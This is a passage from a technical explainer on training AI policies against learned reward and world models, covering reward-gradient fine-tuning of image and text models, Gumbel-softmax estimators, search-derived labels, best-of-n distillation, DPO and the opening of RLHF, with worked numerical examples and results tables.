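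With enough training on the aesthetic predictor, the images also became nearly identical, because average reward is highest when the policy always produces the best-scoring image. Randomly disabling up to 95% of the predictor's units during training did not prevent this. A bonus for differences between images made them more varied but lowered their aesthetic scores, and some came out overly stylized. Scaling down the LoRA weights after training limited overfitting to one reward model more than stopping early or penalizing departures from the original model did.

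### Newer image methods and what people think of the results

*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) names two kinds of damage: *semantic collapse*, in which the content becomes unrecognizable, and *diversity collapse*, in which the images become too similar.

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) shows that the range of images also shrinks steadily during training with GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm that does not use reward gradients. GRPO generates a group of outputs for each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The paper's remedy, DRIFT, kept significantly more diversity at the same reward than GRPO with a penalty for departing from the original model.

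*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the most informative recent comparison. It uses FLUX.1-dev, a much newer image model than Stable Diffusion 1.4, and proposes two changes to DRaFT.

The first, Direct-Align, allows training on early steps without a long chain of derivatives. It starts from a finished image and adds known noise in a known amount. The network removes a small part of that noise, and a formula subtracts the rest exactly. This gives a clear image to score, even if the noisy version was almost unrecognizable, and the gradient passes through the network only once.

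The second change is to the reward, because preference models have known biases. According to Shen and colleagues, HPSv2 favors reddish images, PickScore favors purple ones, and ImageReward favors overexposed ones. Their method, SRPO, scores the same image twice, once with desirable words added to the prompt and once with undesirable ones, and uses the difference as the reward. Suppose an image scores 0.30 with the desirable words and 0.27 with the undesirable ones. If a red tint adds 0.02 to both scores, the difference is still 0.03, so adding red does not raise the reward. The subtraction would not cancel a bias that depends on the added words.

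Shen and colleagues trained every method on HPSv2.1, then asked trained annotators to rate images for 500 prompts. ReFL, one of the methods compared, is older than DRaFT but related to it, and scores a one-step estimate of the finished image. DanceGRPO is a version of GRPO for image models.

| Method | Gradient through the reward model? | HPSv2.1 score | Rated excellent overall | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
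| Original FLUX.1-dev | – | 0.289 | 5.3% | – |
| ReFL | Yes | 0.298 | 3.1% | 16 |
| DRaFT-LV | Yes | 0.296 | 4.7% | 24 |
| DanceGRPO | No | 0.297 | 3.7% | 480 |
| Direct-Align | Yes | 0.294 | 3.9% | 16 |
| SRPO | Yes, through a difference of scores | 0.289 | 29.4% | 5.3 |

DRaFT-LV reached nearly the same predicted reward as DanceGRPO in one-twentieth of the computing time. But all four methods that maximized the ordinary score produced fewer excellent images than the original model. SRPO left that score unchanged and produced more than five times as many. The choice of reward mattered much more here than the choice between a reward gradient and reinforcement learning.

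The size of SRPO's advantage is somewhat uncertain because Shen and colleagues, most of whom work at Tencent, evaluated their own method and reimplemented ReFL and DRaFT-LV themselves. They also designed SRPO to improve realism and texture detail, and the annotators rated realism and detail, among other qualities.

### From choosing a token to blending tokens

A language model calculates a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, converts the logits into probabilities and samples one token. The reward model then looks up that token's *embedding*, the vector that represents it. The reward's gradient can reach the embedding but not the logits, because a tiny change in the logits usually leaves the sampled token the same and occasionally replaces it with another.

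The *Gumbel-softmax* relaxation gets around this in two steps. The first is to separate the randomness from the logits, as the formula a = μ + σε does for a continuous action. Imagine a race in which token i finishes after a random waiting time and wins if it finishes first. Give it a rate of e^(ℓ_i), where ℓ_i is its logit. For waiting times of the standard memoryless kind (exponential), the chance of winning is the token's share of the total rate:

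e^(ℓ_i) / Σ_j e^(ℓ_j)

This is exactly the probability that the language model assigns to the token. To simulate the waiting time, draw a uniform random number u_i between 0 and 1 and compute −log(u_i) / e^(ℓ_i). Taking the negative logarithm turns the shortest time into the largest value of

ℓ_i + g_i, where g_i = −log(−log u_i)

The term g_i is called Gumbel noise. Adding it to each logit and picking the largest total is the same as sampling from the language model. All the randomness is now in the noise, but picking the largest total still has no useful derivative.

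The second step replaces that hard choice with a smooth one:

y_i = e^((ℓ_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j e^((ℓ_j + g_j)/τ)

Each token now gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how evenly they are spread. Suppose the totals for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | "great" | "fine" | "awful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
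| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The reward model then receives a weighted average of the three embeddings. Its gradient passes through the averaging weights to the logits, and from there to the policy's parameters. At a low temperature, the average is close to the embedding of a real token, but its derivatives become unstable because a small change in the logits can shift nearly all the weight to another token.

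### Real tokens forward, blended tokens backward

DreamerV2 used the straight-through estimator for its discrete internal states, and the same trick works for text. Let h be a list with a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 for every other, and let y be the list of Gumbel-softmax weights. The network uses

h + y − stop(y)

where stop(y) has the same value as y but counts as a constant during backpropagation. In the forward pass the last two terms cancel, so the reward model reads an ordinary token. In the backward pass h and stop(y) have no derivative, so the gradient passes through y.

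The relaxed and straight-through versions both introduce errors. Suppose an embedding is a single number, two words are at −1 and 1, and the reward model squares its input. Each word gets a reward of 1. An equal blend of the two is at 0 and gets no reward, so the relaxed version undervalues a policy that uses each word half the time. The straight-through version computes the correct reward for the word at 1, but the slope there is 2. Extending that slope to the word at −1 gives a predicted reward of −3, although the real reward is 1.

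The reward model must also meet two requirements that ordinary reinforcement learning does not impose. It must share the generator's vocabulary, because weights over one vocabulary have no direct meaning in another. If the generator splits "unhappy" into two tokens and the reward model treats it as one, there is no simple way to match them. If the method uses blends of word embeddings in the forward pass, the reward model must also score them sensibly, even though they never appeared in its training data.

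### GRADE

*GRADE* (Nel, 2026) used these techniques instead of reinforcement learning to fine-tune Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters. Given the opening of a film review from the IMDB dataset, the policy had to write a positive continuation of up to 64 tokens. The reward model was a second copy of Qwen3-4B with a small classifier on top, trained on the sentiment labels of 5,000 other reviews. Each token the policy produced became its next input, so the gradient passed through the whole continuation as well as the reward model.

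Each method trained for 250 steps, with 16 prompts per step. Nel then tested it on 25,000 reviews that had played no part in training:

| Method | Test reward | Reported gradient variance | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE with straight-through | 0.763 | 0.003 | About 2 hours |
| GRADE with blended tokens | 0.590 | 68.44 | About 2 hours |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.050 | About 1 hour |
| PPO | 0.510 | – | About 1.5 hours |

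The straight-through version had the highest reward by a wide margin. Nel reports that its gradient variance was more than 14 times lower than REINFORCE's, but calls the same figures standard deviations in the text of the paper. If they are standard deviations, the variance was lower by a factor of about 200 or more.

Nel also argues that, under mild conditions, the Gumbel-softmax gradient never has higher variance than the score-function gradient. This does not hold in general, because in the experiment the variance with blended tokens was more than 1,000 times that of REINFORCE. Nel attributes this to a mismatch between soft and hard tokens. The temperature may also have contributed. The plan was to lower it from 2 to 0.5 over 2,000 steps, but training stopped after 250, when it was still about 1.8, so the blends stayed far from real tokens.

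GRADE is promising, but one author tested it on one small task, and the same learned classifier provided both the training signal and the test score. The test reward of 0.763 means that the classifier rated the continuations as positive, but they may not have been good reviews. GRADE also moved the policy much further from the original model than REINFORCE did. The KL divergence, which measures how much the output probabilities changed, was about 10 to 12 for GRADE and close to zero for REINFORCE. All methods used the same learning rate, so REINFORCE may have been learning too slowly. Nel's significance tests compare rewards from the end of training rather than repeated runs with different random seeds, so they don't show how much the ranking depends on luck.

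### A larger trial on a different kind of language model

No independent replication of GRADE seems to have appeared. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) is the closest larger trial, using models with at least seven billion parameters, five datasets and four reward models. Its policies are diffusion language models, which start with every token hidden and reveal a few at a time, in any order. Before each reveal, the method follows the reward model's gradient to adjust the probabilities at the hidden positions.

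Their method, EntRGi, feeds the reward model a weighted average of a blend and a real token sampled from the policy. The real token's weight is the entropy of the policy's probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread, divided by its maximum possible value. The method therefore relies on the sampled token when the policy is very uncertain, and uses the blend almost unchanged when the policy is nearly certain, because the blend then already resembles a real token.

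This rule has a weakness when the policy is split evenly between two tokens. The blend is then as far as it can be from both, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 the entropy is only 6% of its maximum, so the sampled token makes up only 6% of the mixture the reward model receives. Tejaswi and colleagues still report consistent improvements over earlier guidance methods.

They also trained the policy on the texts it had generated under this guidance, and report a 70% relative improvement over diffu-GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm for diffusion language models. This supports the idea that reward gradients can help with text at a more realistic scale. It doesn't confirm GRADE's result for ordinary language models, which generate text from left to right, so the gradient has to pass back through their earlier outputs.

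### Optimizing the text itself

The writer Gwern suggested a more radical simplification in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, an account of experiments he ran in late 2019 and early 2020. He argued that if a reward model can score a piece of text or music, there is no need to train a policy. One could instead start with a sequence and change it by gradient ascent to maximize the reward model's score. He suspected that reinforcement learning wasted data and samples by treating the reward model as a black box.

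In a 2020 online discussion of the idea, one commenter said that nobody seemed to have tried it, though there were similar methods. Nel's review of earlier work includes PPLM, a 2019 method that steered text with gradients through soft token representations. For images, Clark and colleagues tested DOODL, which optimizes the starting noise separately for each image. With 20 adjustments per image, generation took about 60 times as long as usual, whereas a model fine-tuned with DRaFT generates images at normal speed.

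A bigger problem is that gradient ascent efficiently finds adversarial examples, which are outputs that score highly without being good. Gwern's reward model performed poorly, and such examples easily fooled it. Without a policy, nothing keeps the sequence looking like language or music either.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *∇-Reasoner*, do something close to what Gwern proposed, but they keep the language model. It first writes a complete answer to a mathematics problem. The method then treats the logits of every token in the answer as adjustable numbers and runs gradient descent on

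−λ × predicted reward − log(probability of the text under the language model)

where λ sets the weight of the reward. The second term penalizes text that the language model finds implausible. A straight-through estimator connects the logits to real tokens.

The method uses the optimized answer only to choose the next token. If the adjusted logits lead to a different token, the language model writes a new continuation from there. The method keeps the new token only if the resulting answer gets a higher score from the reward model than the old one. It then moves to the next position, skipping tokens to which the language model already gave high probability. A misleading gradient can therefore waste computation, but it can't make the method keep a change that lowers the reward model's score.

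With Qwen-2.5-7B as the language model, the accuracies were:

| Test | One ordinary answer | Best of 8 by predicted reward | Most common of 8 | Trained with GRPO | ∇-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 43.8% | 70.2% | 69.8% | 70.8% | 71.0% |
| AMC | 33.0% | 50.1% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 51.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 20.8% | 23.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 15.0% |

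These results are more convincing than GRADE's in one respect, because the final measure is whether the answer is correct, not how a reward model scores it. But most of the improvement over a single answer comes from generating eight answers and keeping the best (best-of-8). The gradient added 0.8 percentage points to best-of-8 on MATH-500, or four problems. The gain over best-of-8 was larger with two instruction-tuned models, at 2.6 and 3.6 points.

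The proportion of rejected changes is better evidence that the gradient carries useful information. If eight random answers are drawn one at a time and the best so far is kept, the second has a one-in-two chance of improving on the first, the third has a one-in-three chance of beating both, and so on. On average, 66% of the eight will fail to improve on what came before. With gradient-adjusted tokens, only 29% to 40% failed. Part of the benefit may come from revising an answer instead of starting again, so a cleaner comparison would have resampled the same uncertain tokens without the gradient.

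Wang and colleagues report up to 40.2% fewer model calls than sampling methods. They count generating one token and processing a whole sequence in parallel as one call each, so the time saved could be quite different. They used Qwen-based reward models for Qwen and Llama-based ones for Llama so that the vocabularies matched.

### Why exact checkers offer no gradient

For many tasks, the best available reward comes from a program, not a learned model. A *unit test* runs a piece of code on an input and checks the output. Suppose a function should accept anyone aged 18 or over, but the policy generated `age > 18` instead of `age >= 18`. A test with an age of 18 would fail, and changing one token would fix the code.

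The test result doesn't show which token to change. An interpreter can't run a blend of 60% ">" and 40% ">=", so there is no output to differentiate. A straight-through estimator gives the interpreter a real program and can pass a gradient from the token to the logits. But it first needs the gradient of the reward with respect to the token, and the interpreter returns only "failed". Counting the tests passed gives more detail, but the score still rises in jumps, with zero gradient in between.

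Some programs can be rewritten to provide a gradient. Clark and colleagues built a differentiable version of JPEG compression and used it to train an image model to make pictures that compress well. This was possible because JPEG mostly does arithmetic on pixel values, and small changes to a picture have small effects, whereas changing one symbol in a program can make it crash.

A developer can also train a reward model to predict whether code will pass its tests. This restores the gradient, but the policy optimizes the prediction and can find code that looks correct but fails. Nel accepts that PPO may be the better choice when the reward function needs discrete text.

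Gumbel-softmax can still be useful with an exact checker. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) has a language model reason in blended tokens and adds Gumbel noise so that the reasoning varies between attempts. A GRPO-style update then uses the noise and a verifiable reward to adjust the token probabilities. The blends are differentiable with respect to the policy's logits, but the checker is a black box, so the policy still learns by reinforcement.

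## Using the model to produce supervised training targets

The learned model scores several candidate actions, the scores become labels, and the policy trains on those labels as if they were correct answers someone had supplied. The score doesn't need to be differentiable, so this works for text tokens, button presses and the results of a program's checks.

### From scores to labels

Suppose a policy has to choose among three actions, and the model predicts rewards of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5. The simplest label is the action with the highest predicted reward, so the policy trains with cross-entropy to output the second action, just as an image classifier trains to output "cat". This hard label omits that the third action is nearly as good and the first is much worse.

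Soft labels keep that information by giving each action a share proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the predicted reward and β controls how strongly differences in reward affect the shares. With β = 0.2, the three exponentials are about 2.7, 33.1 and 12.2, so the shares are 0.06, 0.69 and 0.25. The loss is −Σ q(a) log π(a), where q(a) is the share of action a.

| Label | Action 1 (0.2) | Action 2 (0.7) | Action 3 (0.5) |
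|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Soft, β = 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Soft, β = 1 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Soft, β = 0.2, starting policy of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

The exponential comes from a standard objective, which is to maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a starting policy π₀. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, derives the solution. Define

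π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective then equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are equal, so the best policy is π*. The first two soft labels in the table assume a uniform π₀. In the last row, the starting policy rarely chooses the second action, so the KL penalty makes the third action's share the largest.

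The labels are only as good as the model's predictions. If the model overrates the first action and scores it 0.9, that action becomes the hard label, and the policy trains on it exactly as it would on a correct label.

### Scoring every action in a replayed world

A car has few controls, so it is possible to score every action. *Learning to drive from a world on rails* (Chen, Koltun and Krähenbühl, 2021) combines nine steering settings with three throttle settings and adds braking, for 28 actions. But an action's value depends on what the car and the traffic do next. If other drivers could respond to every action, five steps from a single moment would lead to 28⁵, or about 17 million, possible futures.

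Chen and colleagues avoided this by assuming that the car's actions affect only the car, so other vehicles and pedestrians move exactly as they did in a recording. This left only the car's own dynamics to learn, and a simple formula for vehicle motion was enough. They learned the formula's few parameters from 2,400 frames of random driving.

Because the traffic no longer depends on the car, a single table for each recorded moment can hold the value of every state the car could be in. Each table covered 96 × 96 positions, four speeds and five orientations. The algorithm starts at the end of the recording and works backward, computing

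Q_t(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ V_{t+1}(s′) and V_t(s) = the highest Q_t(s, a) over all actions

where s′ is the car's predicted next state. This method, *dynamic programming*, also evaluates positions that the car never occupied. It therefore needs a reward formula that applies to any position, such as 1 for being in the right lane at the right speed and less for deviating.

A real car would have only camera images and a speed reading, not a table of everyone's positions. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a policy network to choose among the 28 actions using only those inputs. They trained it to maximize the average Q under the policy plus α times the policy's entropy. For any one state, this objective is highest when the probabilities are proportional to exp(Q/α), which are the soft labels for a uniform starting policy, although the objective is not cross-entropy on those labels. As in the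 CIFAR-10 experiment, every training example includes a value for every action, so training doesn't require sampling actions from the policy.

On the public leaderboard of CARLA, a driving simulator, the method scored 31.4, compared with 25.0 for the previous leader, a direct reinforcement learning system that used 40 times as much data. Another experiment used the same car model but trained the policy as Dreamer does, by backpropagating through predicted steps. In the training town, that policy completed 44% of straight routes and no routes with turns, while the policy trained on action values completed every route of both kinds. Chen and colleagues built the Dreamer baseline themselves and suspect that its training data contained too few turns, so the result doesn't prove that targets are better than gradients.

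Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is false. A driver who would have slowed down to let the car merge keeps going in the replay, so the labels can't show that merging was possible. The results suggest that labels from a simple but wrong model can still be good enough to train on.

### Labels from search

In a board game the opponent does respond, and there are far too many positions for a table. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, obtained labels from a search instead. They tested their method, *expert iteration*, on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board:

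1. The current policy plays games, and the algorithm selects positions from them.
2. From each position, a *Monte Carlo tree search* plays out thousands of continuations, concentrating on moves that have done well so far.
3. The policy trains to predict which moves the search preferred.
4. The improved policy guides the next search toward promising moves, which gives better labels.

The hard label is the move that the search tried most often. The soft label is the fraction of tries each move received, so a move tried in 6,000 of 10,000 continuations gets 0.6. Networks trained on hard and soft labels predicted the search's most-tried move about equally well, with errors of 47.0% and 47.7%. But the network trained on soft labels was about 50 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to winning 57% of games against the other. Soft labels penalize the network less for confusing two nearly equal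 moves, so training concentrates on positions where the choice matters.

A policy network greatly improves the search. Guided search beat unguided search in 97% of games, while unguided search with twice as many continuations won only 56%. Selecting positions from the policy's own games also provides labels for the policy's mistakes, and the car that copied a human driver had no such labels.

*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classifies expert iteration as a form of approximate policy iteration, a reinforcement learning scheme that repeatedly improves a policy using estimates of its value. AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi, is another example.

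Anthony and colleagues' program and AlphaZero both searched with the exact rules of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which searches with a learned environment model. One network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, the hidden state. A second takes the hidden state and a possible action and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. A third predicts the policy's move probabilities and the value of the position. The hidden state doesn't have to contain enough information to redraw the screen, as long as these predictions are accurate.

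For training, MuZero unrolls the model for five steps along a recorded game and compares its predictions with three targets:

| Prediction | Target |
|---|---|
| Reward | The reward that followed in the real game |
| Move probabilities | The fraction of search tries each move received |
| Value | The final result in board games; in Atari, the real rewards over several steps plus the search's estimate of the rest |

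MuZero matched AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi without knowing the rules. On the Atari game Ms. Pacman, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced its training objective with Q-learning, a standard form of direct reinforcement learning, and removed the search. This version learned more slowly and reached a much lower score. They suspect that search provides a stronger learning signal. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze repeats the search on old games with the latest networks to give old states new training targets.

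Search can improve the labels only if the model is right about moves the policy would not normally make. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that MuZero's model was less accurate for evaluating policies further from the one that collected the data. This limits how much search can improve on the current policy. Guiding the search with the policy reduces the problem by keeping most of the search close to familiar actions.

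### Training on the best of n samples

A language model has too many possible responses to score them all. *Best-of-n* sampling instead generates n responses and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. It requires no training, but every answer requires n generations, and the system can't show an answer while it is still being written. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) cites the second problem as the reason best-of-n is infeasible in a live voice system. Training the policy to imitate the highest-scoring responses avoids both problems.

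Let u be the fraction of the original policy's responses that score lower than a given response. Best-of-n multiplies that response's probability by n uⁿ⁻¹. With n = 16, a median response becomes about 2,000 times less likely, one at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times more likely, and the best possible one becomes 16 times more likely.

The KL divergence from the original policy is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning responses. For the best of n samples, log u averages −1/n, so the divergence is

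log n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers had commonly treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The derivation assumes all the samples are different. If a policy has only two equally likely responses, best-of-n can at most double the probability of the better one, so the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, however large n is. For long texts, where any particular response is very unlikely, the formula is nearly exact.

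*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) showed that best-of-n comes close to the highest win rate possible for its KL divergence. With n = 16, the selected response beats a single ordinary response 16 times out of 17, and no policy with the same KL divergence could win even one percentage point more often. But the proof assumes the reward is correct. With a learned reward model, a larger n also makes it more likely that a response is selected because the model scored it wrongly.

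In theory, maximizing the likelihood of the winners reproduces the best-of-n policy, given enough data. Gui and colleagues found that this method, which discards all but one of every n samples, barely improved on the original policy in practice. Their alternative, BoNBoN, also trains the policy on the contrast between the best and worst samples, and produced substantially higher win rates. *BOND* (2024) starts from a formula for the best-of-n distribution and trains the policy to match it.

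### Weighting every sample

*Reward-weighted regression* keeps all the samples and multiplies the log-likelihood of each by a weight that rises with its reward, commonly exp(r/β). If three sampled responses score 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5, their weights are in the same proportions as the soft labels, 0.06 to 0.69 to 0.25. The samples come from the original policy, so their frequencies already reflect π₀. With enough samples, the trained policy approaches π* without the need to list every possible action.

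In the street example, the phone user's policy starts with a mean of 0, and the reward is −(a − 3)². If she weights each position by exp(r/β) with β = 4, the weighted average is 1, so training moves her mean to 1. If she keeps the spread at 1 and repeats the process with new samples, the next means are 1.67, 2.11 and 2.41. A smaller β would move the mean further in one round. With β = 0.2 and unlimited samples, the weighted average is 2.73. But only about one sample in 44 lies beyond position 2, so in a small batch, the few samples that happened to land closest to 3 would determine nearly the whole result.

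### When one round is enough

One round is enough when the candidates already include a good action for every state the policy will face. This was roughly true in Chen and colleagues' driving system, which scored all 28 actions from many positions the car had never occupied. One round is also enough when the goal is only to match best-of-16 quality with a single sample.

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that one round of such training makes the policy only as good as best-of-n of the original policy, and that going further takes more rounds. If training reproduces best-of-4 perfectly, picking the best of four samples from the new policy is equivalent to picking the best of 16 from the original one, and a third round would be equivalent to best-of-64. According to *Faster WIND* (2024), BOND can repeat the process by slowly moving its reference policy toward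 the trained one.

Repeated rounds also help with problems that the policy rarely solves. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, a batch of 16 attempts has a 15% chance of containing a correct solution. Once training raises the success rate to 10%, the chance is 81%, and the next round produces far more correct solutions to train on. If the success rate is zero, no attempt provides a correct solution to imitate.

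However, each new round trains on data that the previous policy produced, so the training data depend on the policy again, as in reinforcement learning. A mistake in one round affects which actions the next round tries, and a policy that stops trying an action gets no more evidence about it. The policy also moves further from the original. With exponential weights, five rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.2, unless something keeps the policy close to the original.

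### The same gradient under another name

Imitating one's own successes is closely related to the score-function gradient. Suppose a fixed policy ν generated the samples, and the loss weights each sample's log-likelihood by its reward:

L = −E[r(a) log π(a)], with a drawn from ν

Neither ν nor the reward depends on the weights of π, so the direction that lowers the loss is

−∇L = E[r(a) ∇ log π(a)], with a drawn from ν

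If ν is the current policy, this is the score-function gradient, so the first step of reward-weighted likelihood training on fresh samples is a REINFORCE step. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the loss is the ordinary likelihood loss on only the successful samples.

The two methods differ after that step because π changes and ν does not. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this derivation and notes that training on another policy's samples fits that policy's reward-weighted distribution and does not necessarily follow the current policy's gradient.

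Suppose the policy starts out uniform over the three actions with rewards of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5, and the weights are the rewards themselves. Fitting the first set of samples has a fixed answer, like any supervised problem, and training stops at probabilities of 0.14, 0.50 and 0.36. Drawing new samples from the updated policy and training again weights each probability by its reward a second time. After ten rounds, the second action, which has the highest reward, has a probability of 97%, and further rounds keep raising it.

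Subtracting a baseline is harmless on fresh samples, but it makes some weights negative. On a fixed dataset, negative weights cause the same problem as a loss that only lowers the probability of bad tokens, and the loss is no longer an imitation loss.

### Direct preference optimization

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) also trains a language model with a supervised loss, but it has no separate reward model. It uses the human choices between pairs of responses that would normally train one. The derivation starts from the formula for π*, with a reference policy π_ref in place of π₀, and solves it for the reward:

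r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Here x is the prompt and y is a response. Z would require a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. But log Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss. Putting the trained policy in place of π* gives

loss = −log σ(β log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

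The quantity β log(π/π_ref) acts as the reward model's score. If β = 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, their scores differ by 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14. This gives a predicted probability of 53% that the chosen response is preferred. Training continues to widen the gap without sampling new responses.

Because the loss depends only on that gap, it can fall even while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response's probability falls further. Lambert reports that this happens in practice and may raise the probability of responses that aren't in the data. The pairs also often come from older or different models, so they may not cover the current policy's mistakes. Online versions of DPO generate new responses during training and get new preferences for them, sometimes from a reward model. This improves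 coverage but loses much of DPO's simplicity.

### Asking for a high return

*Return-conditioned supervised learning* doesn't need preferences or an explicit reward model. It computes the total reward that followed each state in recorded sequences of actions, then trains the policy by maximum likelihood to predict the recorded action from the state and that return. To use the policy, one inputs the current state and a high return.

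This can work well when outcomes are nearly deterministic and the recordings include complete, successful sequences from the states that matter. It fails when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 5, while a risky one gives 10 with a probability of 10% and otherwise nothing. Each action appears in half the recordings. Every recording with a return of 10 used the risky action, so a policy conditioned on a return of 10 will always choose it and earn an average of 1. The policy has learned which action probably preceded a good result, rather than which action makes one likely. A reward model trained with squared error would predict 5 for the safe action and 1 for the risky one, and labels based on those predictions would favor the safe action.

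It also can't reliably join partial successes from different recordings. Suppose that in one recording the phone user goes from her home to a crossroads and then into a valley, for a return of 1. In another, she goes from home to a park, for a return of 3. In a third, she starts at a school, passes through the same crossroads and reaches a hilltop, for a return of 10. The best route from home goes through the crossroads to the hilltop, but no recording from home has a return of 10, so a policy given that target at home has no example to follow. If the target is 3, the policy will go to the park. Dynamic programming would give the crossroads the value of the route to the hilltop, then use that value to score the first step from home.

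### Predicting the reward with the policy itself

*Implicit Actor Critic Coupling via a Supervised Learning Framework for RLVR* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced PACS, which tries to turn reinforcement learning on exact checkers into supervised learning by treating the reward as a label that the policy has to predict. The policy writes eight answers to a mathematics problem, and a checker marks each one right or wrong. The score of an answer is β log(π/π_ref), as in DPO, minus the average of that quantity for the other seven answers. The logistic function turns the score into a predicted probability that the answer is right, and cross-entropy compares the prediction with the checker's mark. Raising the prediction for a correct answer requires making that answer more likely relative to the others, so improving the predictions also improves the policy.

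The gradient has two terms, because the weights affect both the predictions and the answers that the policy samples. The first term adjusts each score in proportion to the mark minus the prediction. At the start of training, when the policy equals the reference, every prediction is 50%, so this term is proportional to the score-function gradient with the average reward of the other answers as a baseline. If two of the eight answers are right, each right answer gets a weight of 1 − 1/7, or 0.86, and each wrong one gets −2/7, or −0.29. The updates get smaller as the predictions improve, and Li and colleagues say this keeps the answers more varied.

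The second term is also a score-function gradient, but it weights each answer by how well the policy predicted its mark rather than by whether the answer was right. On its own, this term would favor a wrong answer that the policy confidently predicts is wrong over a right answer whose mark it predicts with little confidence. PACS therefore differs from the usual policy gradient, although it has the same form.

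Li and colleagues argue that PACS can keep learning when all eight answers are wrong, whereas GRPO gets no gradient. Their claim about PACS looks doubtful at the start of training, because the weights in the first term are also zero then. The second term pushes down all eight answers equally, an effect that averages out over many samples.

In the paper's tests, PACS did somewhat better than GRPO. With Qwen3-8B, single-attempt accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition was 46.4% for PACS, 45.3% for GRPO and 42.4% for PPO. PACS can also use a learned reward model instead of a checker, but with the smaller Qwen3-4B this lowered accuracy on the same test from 45.6% to 40.9%.

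### One loss for all of training

Song and colleagues extend the likelihood view to a language model's whole training. Pretraining maximizes the likelihood of collected text, supervised fine-tuning maximizes the likelihood of demonstrations, and their version of reinforcement learning maximizes the likelihood of the model's own correct answers. All three kinds of data can then go into the same batches, with the same loss and different weights.

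MaxRL, the method used for the reinforcement learning data, divides each correct answer's weight by the fraction of attempts that succeeded. Suppose the model solves an easy problem in eight of 16 attempts and a hard one in one of 16. REINFORCE gives the easy problem eight times as much total weight because it has eight times as many successes. MaxRL gives each success on the easy problem a weight of 2 and the single success on the hard problem a weight of 16, so each problem has a total weight of 16. Both methods train the model to imitate the same answers and differ only in how much weight they give each problem.

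Training with the shared loss still requires new samples, so a copy of the model keeps generating answers throughout. In the runs that Song and colleagues inspected, the available answers came from versions of the model that were 12 to 44 updates old, so the updates only approximate the current policy's gradient. PPO and GRPO also limit how far each update can go, and with those limits they may not fit the likelihood formula.

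The practical benefit seems to come from mixing the data. Without mixing, the unified system scored 24.8% on mathematics, about the same as conventional training in stages (24.2%). Mixing in earlier training data reduced forgetting. It also lowered coding accuracy at first, but after further training on code, the mixed models overtook the model trained in stages. The largest model in these experiments had 0.76 billion parameters, and most runs used only one reinforcement learning task at a time.

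## Reinforcement learning inside a learned model

In the most common use of a learned model, only the model is trained by supervised learning. Developers train a reward model or a dynamics model, substitute it for the human judge or the environment, and then train the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy gets a score from the model, and sometimes a next observation, but no gradient and no target to imitate.

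### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a language model that can already write fluently. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The policy writes two or more responses to each prompt, and annotators choose the better one.
2. Developers train a reward model on these choices with the Bradley–Terry loss.
3. The policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, traditionally PPO, makes the better ones more probable.
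4. In some versions, annotators then compare responses from the improved policy, since it may have moved beyond the reward model's data. The developers retrain the reward model and continue.

The score in step 3 is only part of the reward. Developers also subtract a KL penalty, so the reward for response y to prompt x is

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

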